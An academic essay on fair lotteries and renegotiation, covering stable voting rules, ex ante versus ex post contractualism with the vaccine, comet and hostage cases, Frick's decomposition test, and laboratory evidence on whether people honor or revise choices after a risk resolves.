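An agreement to draw lots survives renegotiation largely because changing it requires everyone's consent. Suppose instead that three children draw lots for one treat and a majority can order a new draw. The two losers have nothing now and would each have a one-third chance in another draw, so they outvote the winner. The next two losers do the same, and the mother again faces endless tossing, this time without any inconsistency in anyone's preferences. Two of the children could also agree before the first draw to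 exclude the third, raising each one's chance from a third to a half.

For this reason, how a group may change its rules matters as well as which rules it has. *Choosing How to Choose* (Barbera and Jackson, 2000) describes a constitution as one voting rule for ordinary business and a possibly different one for changing the constitution. A constitution is self-stable if the society would keep it when voting under its rule for changes. *Stable constitutions* (Jeong and Kim, 2023) separates interim stability, where people's preferences are still private when they vote on a change, from ex post stability, where everyone knows them. A family could let a majority choose the film but require everyone's consent to repeat a draw.

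Using a single rule for both purposes is much harder. Hermida-Rivera and Kerman (2025), in *Binary Self-Selective Voting Rules*, ask which voting rules would choose themselves over any one rival. If voters may have any strict preferences, the only such rules that treat all options alike and respect unanimous choices are dictatorships, in which one voter always gets their way. If there is always an option that beats every other by a strong enough majority, choosing it is the only rule of this kind that also treats all voters alike. But three children dividing up the chances of a single treat have no such option, because whatever the split, two of them can agree on another that gives both of them more and the third child less.

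## Complaints from those who lose a fair risk

Ben won't get a second toss if Abby has to agree to it, but he may still have a moral complaint. Contractualists, who judge acts by the complaints that individuals could make against them, have studied how people can object to a risk that turned out badly for them. In most of their cases, someone's life is at stake.

T. M. Scanlon set out the leading version of contractualism in *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998). It holds that an act is wrong if someone could reasonably reject the principles that permit it, and that the grounds for rejection must be personal, such as harm to one individual. Contractualists therefore compare complaints person by person and choose the option against which the strongest complaint is weakest. In Scanlon's example, a worker in a television transmitter room is getting painful electric shocks, and freeing him would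 interrupt a World Cup match for fifteen minutes. Contractualists would free him however many millions are watching, because no single viewer would lose anything comparable.

That example contains no uncertainty. When an act only creates a risk, contractualists can measure complaints in two ways:

- Ex ante contractualism uses each person's prospects before the act. A complaint against a risk is the complaint against the harm itself, multiplied by that person's chance of suffering it.
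- Ex post contractualism uses the results. Whoever ends up harmed has a complaint at full strength, however unlikely it was that the harm would fall on that person.

### A million children and three vaccines

Frick (2015), in *Contractualism and social risk*, defends the ex ante version with a story about a virus that will kill a million children unless they all receive a vaccine. There are three candidates:

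- Vaccine 1 saves every child but permanently paralyzes one of each child's legs.
- Vaccine 2 gives each child a 99.9 percent chance of surviving unharmed and a 0.1 percent chance of dying, independently of the others.
- Vaccine 3 saves 999,000 children unharmed but does nothing for 1,000 others, whose names we know and whose genes make it useless to them.

Rüger (2018), in *On Ex Ante Contractualism*, sets the utility of a healthy life at 10, life with a paralyzed leg at 8 and death at 0. If a child's complaint is the loss compared with a healthy life, the strongest complaints are:

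| | Ex ante | Ex post |
|---|---|---|
| Vaccine 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Vaccine 2 | 0.01 | 10 |
| Vaccine 3 | 10 | 10 |

The ex ante version ranks vaccine 2 first and vaccine 3 last. The ex post version ranks vaccine 1 first and ranks the other two equally, because the chance that vaccine 2 saves all million children is practically zero.

Frick argues for vaccine 2 by starting with a single child, Ann. A guardian who cared only about Ann would choose it, since it gives her an expected utility of 9.99 and vaccine 1 gives her only 8. Adding a second child with the same prospects creates no conflict, because one child's dose takes nothing from the other, and the same is true of every further child, up to a million. Whatever happens afterwards, we can tell each family that we did what was best for their child, which we could not say if we had chosen vaccine 1. Rüger rejects the argument but calls it "very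 seductive".

### Why Scanlon began to discount

In 1998 Scanlon did not discount complaints by the chance of harm. A low chance mattered only because it limited the precautions that people could reasonably demand of one another. James (2012), in *Contractualism's (Not So) Slippery Slope*, objects that the burden of taking precautions is then only another complaint, and a weak one compared with somebody's early death. For example, a plane will eventually crash and kill someone on the ground, and no passenger's interest in a quick journey compares with that. Higher speed limits and large construction projects also kill people. Elizabeth Ashford argued in 2003 that contractualism is therefore very demanding, which weakens a standard reason for preferring it to utilitarianism.

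Scanlon later gave up the ex post view, in a 2013 reply to Zofia Stemplowska, and credited an earlier version of Frick's article.

James also defends the ex ante version by arguing that principles have to guide people who don't yet know what will happen. The risk of killing someone on a single drive to the store may be too small for the driver to consider. But a traffic authority can see thousands of such trips, so it should consider the same risk when it sets the rules. Rahul Kumar, who also defends the ex ante version, bases contractualism on a relationship of mutual recognition. A careful driver seems to give other people that recognition even if one of her tires bursts.

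Barbara Fried doubts that either version works. In *Can Contractualism Save Us From Aggregation?* (2012), she points out that practically all harm begins as a risk. Even a gun aimed at your head might misfire when the trigger is pulled. A theory that covers only harms certain to occur would therefore hardly ever apply. She argues that contractualist principles that really avoid adding up harms would rule out all action if extended to ordinary risks. In *Can Contractualism Be Saved?* she adds that discounting helps only in a small set of stylized cases.

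The vaccine story is simplified in that every child has the same odds and the same benefit. Endörfer (2025), in *Contractualism and Compensation for Risk Impositions*, notes that routine risks don't give everyone the same gamble. A new road may endanger a pedestrian who never drives and give her almost nothing in return, so a guardian who cared only about her would oppose it. The ex ante version can still allow the road if her added risk is tiny, but only by making a comparison between people, and the argument from a single child no longer helps.

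### Sure to be harmed, but nobody knows who

Sophia Reibetanz raised the opposite worry in 1998, that discounting neglects people who are certain to be harmed but whom nobody can yet identify. Suppose an unexploded mine will kill one of a hundred workers unless you intervene, and intervening would make you mildly ill. If each worker's complaint counts for only a hundredth of a death, your certain illness might outweigh it. James replies that a one percent chance of death is substantial and easily outweighs a mild illness. That is a good answer for a hundred workers, but it gets weaker as the group grows.

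Otsuka (2015), in *Risking life and limb*, increases the group to forty million. A comet carries a deadly pathogen, and every way of stopping it has a side effect. Under one option, Bob Johnson, who lives in Florida, loses a leg. The alternative puts all forty million Californians at risk, and Otsuka varies how. In the first case, a dust cloud will kill the one Californian who has a certain gene. In the second, a giant roulette wheel in the sky will drop a ball on one Californian at random. In the third, each Californian faces a separate gun with a one in forty million chance of firing. Steuwer (2021), in *Contractualism, Complaints, and Risk*, adds a case in which a gas has a one in forty million chance of killing everyone in California and is otherwise harmless.

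In all four cases the expected number of deaths is one, and given what anyone knows, each Californian's risk is one in forty million. The last three columns show which option each view favors.

| Threat | Chance that anyone dies | Ex ante, by what we know | Ex ante, by objective chance | Ex post |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dust | Certain | Risk California | Take Bob's leg | Take Bob's leg |
| Wheel | Certain | Risk California | Risk California | Take Bob's leg |
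| Guns | 63 percent | Risk California | Risk California | Take Bob's leg |
| Gas | 1 in 40 million | Risk California | Risk California | Risk California |

Frick's version of ex ante contractualism depends on what we know, so it favors risking California every time. Otsuka thinks we should take Bob's leg in the dust and wheel cases. In those cases, somebody will certainly die if we risk California, and it seems wrong to count that death as forty million trivial complaints.

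Rüger makes the same objection with a case in which a villain has locked 26 hostages in glass boxes, one ordinary and 25 reinforced. You must choose whether he shoots at the ordinary box, which kills the hostage inside, or at the other 25, which leaves those hostages slightly disfigured, each with a utility of 9.5. If you don't choose, he kills them all. If you can see that Zeta is in the ordinary box, every contractualist will tell you to spare her. If the boxes are opaque and nobody knows who is where, each hostage has an expected utility of 9.62 if he shoots at the ordinary box and 9.52 if he shoots at the others. An ex ante contractualist then has to let one person die to spare 25 people a minor injury.

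The number of hostages determines who is saved. With 20 hostages, the same calculation would save the person in the ordinary box, even though nobody's injury would change. To Rüger, this looks like the adding up of small harms that contractualists set out to avoid, although Frick's subtitle describes his method as counting the numbers "without aggregating".

Ex post contractualists have their own problem with numbers, because their verdict on a policy can depend on how many people each decision covers. Steuwer imagines polluted water that will make every Californian lose a little finger unless the authorities add a chemical, which has an independent one in forty million chance of killing each person. Across the state, someone will probably die. In Santa Barbara County, with about 450,000 residents, the chance of a death is only about one percent. Suppose that is low enough to justify adding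 the chemical there, and that no other county is larger. Then every county may add the chemical, but the state government may not add it for everyone at once, even though it is hard to see whom the state would wrong that the counties would not.

### The luckless and the doomed

Steuwer proposes to discount complaints by objective chances instead of by what anyone knows. In the dust case, the Californian with the gene already exists and is certain to die if we release the dust, so that person has a full-strength complaint even though we don't know who it is. Before the wheel spins, no particular person is the one whom the ball will hit. Steuwer calls victims of the first kind doomed and victims of the second kind luckless, and argues that contractualists owe justification to actual people, whether or not we know who they are.

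This handles the villain case well, because the hostage in the ordinary box is already doomed. But the view makes permissibility depend on how a risk works. A vaccine that kills one person in four million through random mutations could be permissible, while an equally deadly vaccine that kills people with a rare gene might not be. The view also seems to require that some events are truly random. Steuwer answers that chances can be objective at the level at which people act even if the underlying physics is deterministic. An agent can choose to flip a coin but can't choose the exact force that would make it land heads.

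The distinction also matters for the mother. If she has tossed the coin and covered it with her hand, the odds are still even for all she knows, but the winner is already settled. On Steuwer's view, a child has a real chance only if the coin has not yet landed when the mother commits to its result.

A related dispute concerns identified and statistical victims. Frick describes a trapped miner who will die without an expensive rescue. The same money could reduce the risk of a fatal accident for 100 future miners from 3 percent to 1 percent, saving two lives on average. Each future miner has a complaint worth only 2 percent of a life, so Frick would rescue the trapped miner. An ex post contractualist might fund the safety work instead, but Rüger notes that the view doesn't automatically favor this choice, because the chance that the work would save at least two lives is only about 60 percent.

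With 1,000 future miners, the safety work would save 20 lives on average, but the trapped miner still has the strongest individual complaint. Frick concedes that with enough future miners we should let him die, and appeals to general well-being, a consideration from outside contractualism. Rüger replies that an ex post contractualist can appeal to the same consideration to choose vaccine 2, because a million paralyzed legs are a greater total loss than a thousand deaths. This seems right, so the vaccine example supports the ex ante version less than it first appeared to.

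*Why Contractualism Cannot Accept Equal Treatment for Equal Statistical Loss* (Zameska 2025) defends a preference for known people from within ex post contractualism. Suppose you must either pull the trigger of a revolver aimed at someone, with one bullet in its six chambers, or destroy a closed box that has a one in six chance of containing a person. Zameska would destroy the box. If it is empty, firing the gun would endanger a real person for nobody's sake, and only real people can have complaints. However, a person in the box, if there is one, is as real as the person in front of the gun. The doubt about whether anyone is there concerns what the chooser knows, and it is unclear why it should count against the person inside.

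### When the names come out

Ex ante contractualists may be unable to justify a policy today that they could justify to everyone yesterday. In Rüger's version of the vaccine 3 case, a test has already identified the 1,000 children whom the vaccine will fail, but a computer breakdown has destroyed the link between the results and the names. Each child then has the same prospects as with vaccine 2, so Frick's argument favors this version of vaccine 3 over vaccine 1.

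Suppose health officials order the other vaccine instead of vaccine 1, and a technician recovers the names before anyone has had a dose. A thousand children now have a complaint of 10 against the vaccine ordered, while nobody's complaint against vaccine 1 is more than 2, so the officials must switch to vaccine 1. They could have predicted this, because they would have switched whichever names came out. Similarly, if Ben's mother accepts his argument, she will toss again whichever child wins.

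The officials also have a reason to avoid learning the names, because every child's expected utility falls from 9.99 to 8 if the technician succeeds. Frick discusses a version in which a test could identify the children but would be very expensive, and holds that the officials may vaccinate without it because we can expect them to spend only so much on information. That justification doesn't apply if the test is cheap. The officials would then have to run it and, having seen the results, give every child vaccine 1. The price of the test would therefore determine whether a million children keep the use of both legs, even though the test cures nobody.

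Once the names are out, the doomed children could ask for two different things. Suppose there is another vaccine just like the chosen one, except that it will fail a different 1,000 children, whose names are still unknown. The children on the list might ask for that one instead. Rüger calls this switch an unnecessary "second lottery", which would arbitrarily favor one group over another. Like Ben's request, it is weak because it only moves the loss to others with an equal claim, though here a thousand lives are at stake. The children could also ask for vaccine 1, which is a much stronger request because nobody dies if the officials grant it. Ben can't ask for anything similar, because his mother has no option that leaves both children nearly as well off as a treat would.

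The officials can avoid changing course in several ways. Under Machina's rule, they would count each child's earlier chance of being off the list, keep to the original vaccine, and let a thousand identified children die. That is consistent, but it is much harder to accept than a mother's refusal to toss a second time. An ex post contractualist chooses vaccine 1 from the start and has no reason to reconsider. Steuwer does the same, because the children's genes had doomed them before anyone knew their names.

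Objective chances do not always remove the problem. It still arises whenever a truly random draw picks the victims and someone then has to carry out the harm.

### The decomposition test

Frick assesses procedures of that kind with a decomposition test. We divide a procedure into its separate acts, and each act must be justifiable to each person at the time someone performs it. Suppose a society draws lots to force a few people into dangerous medical experiments, which will save many more lives than they take. Few people would accept this policy, even though it improves everyone's chances of survival before the draw and the argument from a single person therefore seems to support it. Drawing the names may pass the test, but forcing the chosen people into the laboratory fails, so the whole procedure fails. Vaccine 2 passes because nobody has to do anything further to the children it doesn't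 protect.

Steuwer applies the test to Anatol Rapoport's story about a bomber base in the Second World War, though Rapoport could not vouch for its truth. Each pilot had a one in four chance of surviving his missions. If half the pilots had flown with extra bombs and too little fuel to return, the other half could have stayed at home. Choosing the doomed half by lot would have doubled each pilot's chance of survival, but the base rejected the plan. According to the test, the base was right, because ordering the chosen pilots to take off would have sent particular people to certain death.

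Steuwer then changes the story so that every pilot boards a plane and nobody knows which planes carry the bombs. The pilots with empty planes will find out at the first target and fly to safety. As far as anyone knows at takeoff, each pilot has an even chance of surviving, so an ex ante contractualist who goes by what people know could approve the order. Steuwer finds the order no better than the original plan, because half the pilots are already doomed.

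Under the test, as under consequentialism in decision trees, a plan that looks good as a whole can fail at a later step. But an official who applies the test looks ahead and refuses to start a procedure she could not rightly finish. She therefore behaves like a sophisticated chooser and gives up a similar benefit, since the pilots' chance of survival stays at one in four when it could have been one in two. This conflicts with the principle behind the vaccine argument, that we should choose what gives everyone the best prospects. Anyone who accepts both the test and this principle has to explain why prospects can justify imposing a risk through one act but not the same risk through two.

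Counting acts can't be the whole explanation. Imagine a machine that draws the names and starts the experiments at the push of a single button. Nobody performs a second act, but the procedure is no easier to justify to the people strapped into the machine. James suggests, more plausibly, that people have an interest in controlling their own bodies, and that this interest may rule out weighing the lives saved, whatever anyone's probability of harm. On this account, the experiments are wrong because they are forced, and the lottery does not justify them.

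This explanation is harder to apply to the pilots, because they were already under orders. Nir Eyal thinks their case troubles us because the commanders would be killing their own men. Steuwer replies that it would be just as bad if a saboteur had removed the fuel and the commanders declined to call the planes back. The reply is persuasive that the wrong doesn't depend on the commanders doing the killing, but it also turns the case into one of failing to save identifiable people who could easily be saved. On most moral theories, that is wrong regardless of the decomposition test.

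The test causes more trouble in the case of the treat. After the coin lands heads, Ben's complaint against giving Abby the treat amounts to a whole treat, while each child's complaint against another toss amounts to only half a treat. If the mother may consider only what can still happen, handing over the treat fails the test, and she is back to endless tossing. To stop, she must be allowed to cite the first toss to justify herself to Ben. But then the experimenter can cite the lottery to justify himself to his victims. The test therefore needs a further principle about when a past chance counts as a justification, and Ben and his mother disagree about that principle.

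### What can a loser still ask for?

One possible answer to Ben is that he consented to the toss, or would have. Actual consent is the stronger answer. If he agreed to the toss for a chance of winning, he can't fairly reject the result because he lost. Hypothetical consent is less useful here than in the vaccine story, where the same option is best for every child, because each of these two children would most like to get the treat outright. The ex ante case for the toss is only that it reduces the strongest complaint from a whole treat to half a treat. Ex post, one child goes without whatever the mother does, so the complaints don't favor the toss unless unfair treatment is itself a complaint.

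Marc Fleurbaey and Alex Voorhoeve give another reason to distrust hypothetical consent. If we know that someone would agree to a risk only because she lacks information, and that a fully informed guardian would refuse on her behalf, her agreement carries little weight. Steuwer accepts this for the dust, where the person with the gene would refuse if she knew about it. The argument doesn't apply to a coin that has not yet landed, because there is not yet a result for Ben or his guardian to know.

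Steuwer draws on Broome's remark that a person who loses a lottery has grounds for complaint, but would have stronger grounds if they could never have won. On this view, Ben's mother can partly answer his complaint by truthfully telling him that he had a fair chance of winning. The remaining complaint could be a reason to make it up to him later, but it is no reason to toss again.

In *Contractualism and Compensation for Risk Impositions*, Endörfer argues that ex ante contractualism can't show why the victims of ordinary risky activities should receive reasonable compensation. If a pedestrian had no valid complaint against the risk of traffic, and only the risk counts, it is unclear why the driver who injures her owes her anything. Ex ante contractualists could reply that a fair policy should include compensation from the beginning, because it improves the prospects of everyone who might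 be hurt. This reply works where compensation is worth more to the victims than it costs everyone else, but it treats the payment as insurance and not as something owed to a person because she was harmed.

A third answer is Nissan-Rozen's view that Ben's claim lapsed when the treat became Abby's. It explains better than the other two answers why Ben can't demand a second draw, and it doesn't require his complaint to have been small.

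Suppose two patients will die without a drug, and a doctor draws lots for the only dose. The loser's complaint could hardly be greater, but a second draw would expose the winner to the same death, and both patients began with equal claims to the drug. A larger stake makes it more important that the first draw was fair and that the doctor had no second dose, but it doesn't by itself entitle the loser to another chance.

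The answer changes if saving the loser would burden others much less, as it would for the doomed children with vaccine 1. It also changes if losing the draw does not remove the loser's claim. A patient loses her claim to the last dose when it goes to someone else, but a person picked by lottery for an experiment keeps her claim not to be forced into it. Even someone who had agreed to take part could usually withdraw, whereas Ben could not withdraw after agreeing to the toss.

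## What people do after the coin has landed

Machina's story is persuasive partly because the mother's answer to Ben sounds right. But in laboratory experiments, most people in a similar position give the loser another chance.

Andreoni and colleagues recruited 702 subjects at the University of California, San Diego, to divide lottery tickets between two poor families in Kenya. Each lottery had 20 tickets, and the family with the winning ticket received $10. A computer had already divided ten of the tickets unevenly, and the subject divided the other ten. If the computer gave all ten of its tickets to the first family, a subject who wants even chances will give all ten of hers to the second.

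In the central version, the experimenters then draw the winning ticket and tell her only whether it is one of hers. If it is, the second family will get the money unless she accepts an unexpected offer to divide her tickets again. Splitting them five and five gives each family an even chance from then on, but the first family's chance measured from the start becomes ½ + ½ × ½ = ¾. Ben likewise wants a second toss only if he loses the first.

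### How often subjects reversed themselves

One group of 71 subjects had divided tickets only before a draw when they were offered the chance to change their allocations. They changed 68 percent of their allocations, and 79 percent of the subjects changed at least one. Subjects in three other groups had already divided tickets both before and after a draw, but they still changed between 53 and 70 percent.

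Across all four groups, the most common pattern, seen in 44 percent of cases, was to even out the families' overall chances at first and then split the tickets five and five. Subjects evened out the overall chances and then left their allocation alone, as the mother does, in only 17 percent of cases.

These changes might be arbitrary, because someone who cares only about which family gets the money, and finds both equally deserving, is indifferent among all divisions of the tickets. To check this, Andreoni and colleagues offered other subjects a larger prize if they gave all their tickets to the family they had treated less favorably. Subjects refused an extra 10 cents in 75 percent of cases before the draw and 67 percent after it. They refused even an extra $5 almost half the time before the draw.

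Indifference therefore can't explain most of the choices. The evidence against it is weaker for the reversal itself. When subjects had to give up 10 cents of the prize to keep the revised allocation instead of the original, they did so 56 percent of the time, so some of the reversals probably mattered little to the people who made them.

### Inconsistency or another idea of fairness?

A subject who reverses may have wanted even overall chances and undone them by applying the same standard again after the draw. If she knows she does this, she should want to give up the second choice. But she may instead believe that whenever she divides tickets, she should treat the families evenly at that moment, whatever this does to their overall chances. In that case, she would want to keep the second choice.

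Andreoni and colleagues gave 72 subjects the surprise offer in four rounds, then asked them in four more whether they wanted the option to revise. Subjects gave up the option 41 percent of the time, kept it 30 percent of the time, and otherwise said they did not care. The people who gave it up were mostly not the ones who needed to, so these totals support the first explanation less than they seem to. Subjects who had never revised in the early rounds gave up the option more than 65 percent of the time, perhaps to avoid answering twice. Those who had twice switched from even overall chances to a five-five split gave it up only 17 percent of the time and kept it more than half the time. When subjects kept the option, they revised 85 percent of their allocations.

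In another test, 46 subjects had to give instructions in advance for what to do if one of their own tickets won. Someone who wanted even overall chances would have repeated her first allocation. Only 16 percent of the instructions evened out the overall chances, while 57 percent called for a five-five split. The figures were nearly the same when the second choice came as a surprise.

Andreoni and colleagues conclude that some subjects are inconsistent but that most of the evidence favors the second explanation. On their reading, people follow an ethical rule about how to act and don't judge the act by the odds it leads to. They call this "time-consistent non-consequentialism", using "consequentialism" to mean judging acts by what they lead to. The term can be confusing because, in the sense that matters for decision trees, a subject who splits her tickets evenly after the draw *is* a consequentialist,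 since she chooses as she would if the tree began there.

If she also planned to do so, she is dynamically consistent, and by the proof from decision trees she has to give up reduction. In line with this, many subjects in the planning test chose a two-stage plan that favored one family overall, although most people reject such odds in a single draw. These subjects resemble the mother who folds back, who would gladly let a babysitter toss again after Abby has won.

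This reading is plausible, but the planning test supports it less than it seems to. Asking a subject for instructions directs her attention to the moment after the draw, and she may say what would look fair then. Andreoni and colleagues acknowledge that people may reason badly about hypothetical situations. They also note that people may split evenly to avoid responsibility for choosing the winner, which has little to do with fairness.

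The subjects also had less reason than the mother to stand by the first result. Her children expect her to honor the toss, but nobody had promised the families anything, and the first family's advantage came from a computer's uneven division. So a person could reasonably redivide the tickets in San Diego and still refuse Ben.

### When the loser has a say

The Kenyan families made no decisions, but in the random ultimatum game, a pie-division game that Trautmann and Wakker based on the family example, one of the people affected does. Depending on the version, this person, the responder, accepts or rejects both possible divisions before the draw or only the actual one afterwards. Trautmann and Wakker expected people to care about fair chances beforehand, when they can see the whole tree, and about the result afterwards, when the other branch is easy to ignore. At the time, they knew of no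 experiment that had tested directly for this change.

Andreoni and colleagues mention one earlier experiment that did, with a two-player version of the game. A draw determined which player was offered €9 and which was offered €1. If both accepted, they received those amounts, and otherwise each received €2. If both players always accept, each can expect €5 before the draw, but the player offered €1 can get €2 by refusing. The 202 subjects played with either known even odds or a deck of red and black cards in unknown proportions. The table gives the share who accepted the €1.

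| | Deciding before the draw | Deciding after the draw |
|---|---|---|
| Known odds | 37% | 30% |
| Unknown odds | 46% | 24% |

Overall, acceptance was 42 percent before the draw and 27 percent after it, a difference just short of conventional statistical significance. The experimenters also let those who had decided beforehand reconsider after the draw. Of the 21 who had agreed to take €1 and then drew it, 10 backed out. So some people do accept that they had their chance, even when refusing would pay them more, but many who plan to do so change their minds.

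Their reasons for backing out are hard to identify. A player who refuses €1 may want equal results or may just want the extra euro. Andreoni and colleagues add that players may tell themselves a self-serving story after the draw, or change their minds about what the other player will do. Acceptance is ambiguous too. An accepted proposal pays out €10 in total and a rejected one only €4, so someone could accept because the total is larger, not because the draw was fair.

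### Past risks in choices about one's own money

Fairness is not a factor in experiments where people choose only for themselves. Many of these experiments use the common ratio effect, in which people shift toward the gamble when both options become less likely to pay, as in McClennen's example. In *Dynamic Choice and the Common Ratio Effect*, Cubitt, Starmer and Sugden (1998) used real payments to test four principles that together rule out the effect. They found that people violate timing independence, the principle that choosing before or after a risk resolves should make no difference if the two problems are otherwise equivalent.

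That result suggests that people plan one thing and do another, but it doesn't show that past risks influence what they do. *Are Bygones Bygones?* (Cubitt, Ruiz-Martos and Starmer, 2010) tested this influence separately. Each subject had at most one paid choice, between £8 for certain and an 80 percent chance of £14. One group went straight to the choice. Subjects in the other two groups first faced a risk in which they picked squares on a screen, and the three quarters who lost got nothing from the task. Of 377 subjects, 144 reached the choice.

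| What came before | Subjects who chose | Took the gamble |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 48 | 56% |
| One risk | 50 | 48% |
| Six smaller risks | 46 | 52% |

The differences are not significant. Machina's rule implies that people with common ratio preferences should gamble more after surviving a risk, because they evaluate each option as part of the whole lottery, in which both are unlikely to pay. The subjects had such preferences. In hypothetical questions afterwards, 53 percent chose an 80 percent chance of £12 over a certain £8, but 88 percent chose the gamble when the chances of winning either prize were a twentieth as large. If everyone had followed Machina's rule, close to 88 percent should have gambled after the earlier risk, but only about half did. Only 4 of the 144 subjects mentioned the past when explaining their choice.

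With about 50 people in each group, the experiment could have missed a small effect of past risks. It also compares groups, so it can't show whether a few individuals followed the rule. But the result is good evidence that most people don't follow it when choosing for their own money. It fits well with Bradley and Stefánsson's view that a gambler, unlike the mother, has nothing from the past to protect.

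### Breaking a hedge

People behave similarly when they don't know the probabilities. In *Testing Dynamic Consistency and Consequentialism under Ambiguity* (2020), Bleichrodt, Eichberger and colleagues had 157 subjects in Rotterdam bet on a card from a bag of 200. Of the 100 odd-numbered cards, 33 were red, and the rest were blue and yellow in unknown proportions. The even-numbered cards had the same mix. Subjects picked one color to bet on if the card was odd and one if it was even, and a correct bet paid €10.

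Picking blue for odd cards and yellow for even cards is a hedge, because exactly 67 of the 200 cards win however many are blue. That is one more than if the subject picks red for both. But suppose she then learns that the card is odd and may choose again. Blue now has unknown odds, while red wins on exactly 33 of the 100 odd cards. If she dislikes unknown odds, dynamic consistency requires keeping blue, but consequentialism requires switching to red.

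Of the 22 subjects who disliked unknown odds and had hedged, 17 switched to red and 4 kept to their plan. Among all 51 subjects who disliked unknown odds, 47 percent violated dynamic consistency and 26 percent violated consequentialism. Bleichrodt and colleagues note that Dominiak and others also found more violations of dynamic consistency than of consequentialism in an earlier experiment, in which subjects only imagined receiving the information.

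These results warrant some caution. The hedge was worth only 5 cents more than betting on red throughout, so mistakes cost subjects little. Each subject learned only whether the card was odd or only whether it was even, so nobody could see what the same person would have done in the other case. The test of consequentialism also compared bets on two different bags, which subjects may not have regarded as equivalent.

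More importantly, the subjects did not know they would choose again. Hill applies dynamic consistency only to the contingencies a person has in mind, and these subjects expected their bet to be final. Switching to red may show that they had no plan for the news, rather than that they abandoned one. The same objection applies to the first surprise offer in San Diego, but not to the later tests in which subjects knew they could revise.

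### Counting naive, sophisticated and resolute choosers

Experimenters can't observe a plan directly. Hey and Lotito (2007) explain in *Naïve, Resolute or Sophisticated?* that if experimenters ask subjects for a plan without enforcing it, subjects have no incentive to answer honestly, and the question itself may prompt them to plan. If experimenters enforce the plan, subjects are committed to it and no longer face the original problem. The second point also limits what we can learn from the San Diego instructions.

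Hey and Lotito instead used people's behavior to infer how they choose. They gave 50 subjects 12 decision trees and recorded both their choices and what they would bid to play each tree. A naive chooser bids as if she will carry out her best plan, while a sophisticated one bids only for what she expects to do. Hey and Lotito estimated which kind of chooser best fitted each subject's 24 answers.

Hey and Panaccione (2009), in *Myopic, Naive, Resolute or Sophisticated?*, used a simpler task with 71 subjects in Rome. Each subject divided €40 between left and right, learned which side chance had picked, and divided the money on that side between left and right again. A second draw then determined the payment. In one problem, left has a 60 percent chance at every stage. For a hypothetical person who weights probabilities unevenly, the best plan is to put €25.55 on the left and, if left comes up,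 €18.33 of that on the left again. A resolute chooser follows this plan. A naive chooser also starts with €25.55 on the left but then divides it equally. A sophisticated chooser foresees that equal division and divides the original €40 equally. A myopic chooser, who treats the first division as the last, would also divide the €40 equally here, so Hey and Panaccione needed 27 problems with different odds to tell them apart.

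| Experiment | Naive or myopic | Resolute | Sophisticated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hey and Lotito, 50 subjects | 25 | 20 | 5 |
| Hey and Panaccione, 71 subjects | 16 | 39 | 16 |

These numbers are less certain than they look, because for 35 of the 71 subjects in Rome, no type fitted significantly better than all the others. The types also behave identically if a person maximizes expected utility, and only about half of the subjects in each experiment clearly departed from it. Among those 35 in Rome, the best fit was resolute for 24, sophisticated for 7, and naive or myopic for 4.

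The shares also vary with the task. Georgalos (2016) ran an investment experiment with unknown probabilities and found that most subjects who were not neutral toward this ambiguity were sophisticated, and few were naive or resolute. *When Allais meets Ulysses*, which tests dynamic consistency, consequentialism and reduction on the same people, also reports that violations of reduction depend on how large the probabilities are. None of these shares should be taken as the proportion of resolute people in the population.

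The large number of resolute subjects in Rome seems to conflict with the finding that people ignore past risks. One explanation is that the subjects in Rome made a first decision that gave them a reason to form a plan, and had to wait 45 seconds before confirming it. Those who picked squares had made no earlier choice between gambles that they could stand by. If this is right, people may keep to plans, as McClennen hoped, without valuing past risks in the way Machina described. But the experiments can't show whether a resolute subject acted against her preferences or had come to prefer what she had planned.

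### What behavior can say about rationality

A theory that describes most people's choices may still describe an error, just as common mistakes in arithmetic are still mistakes. Bleichrodt and colleagues recommend giving up dynamic consistency only "from a descriptive point of view", and their results don't show that the 17 subjects who abandoned their hedge were right to do so.

Behavior matters more when an argument about rationality depends on a claim about what people want or can do. Thoma thought the more promising argument against people with non-separable preferences was that they would pay to bind themselves. In San Diego, the subjects who reversed most often usually declined to bind themselves even when it was free. In another group of 79 subjects, about 80 percent of those who preferred to keep or give up the second choice would not change their minds for an extra 25 cents on the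 prize. This makes it harder to say that the reversers fail by their own standards, although a person who overlooked the effect on the overall odds would also see no need to bind herself.

The results are also a problem for the mother's defenders. If most people would redivide the tickets, her defenders can't rely on a general intuition that past chances count. They need a reason why past chances count in her case, such as the children's equal claims or the expectation that she will honor the toss.

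It would help to show subjects that their two choices together give one family a three-in-four chance, and then ask which choice, if either, they would take back. Subjects who took back the second would agree with the mother. If they kept both, they would be saying that they had never cared about the overall odds, and Ben could no longer cite their first choice as evidence of inconsistency.
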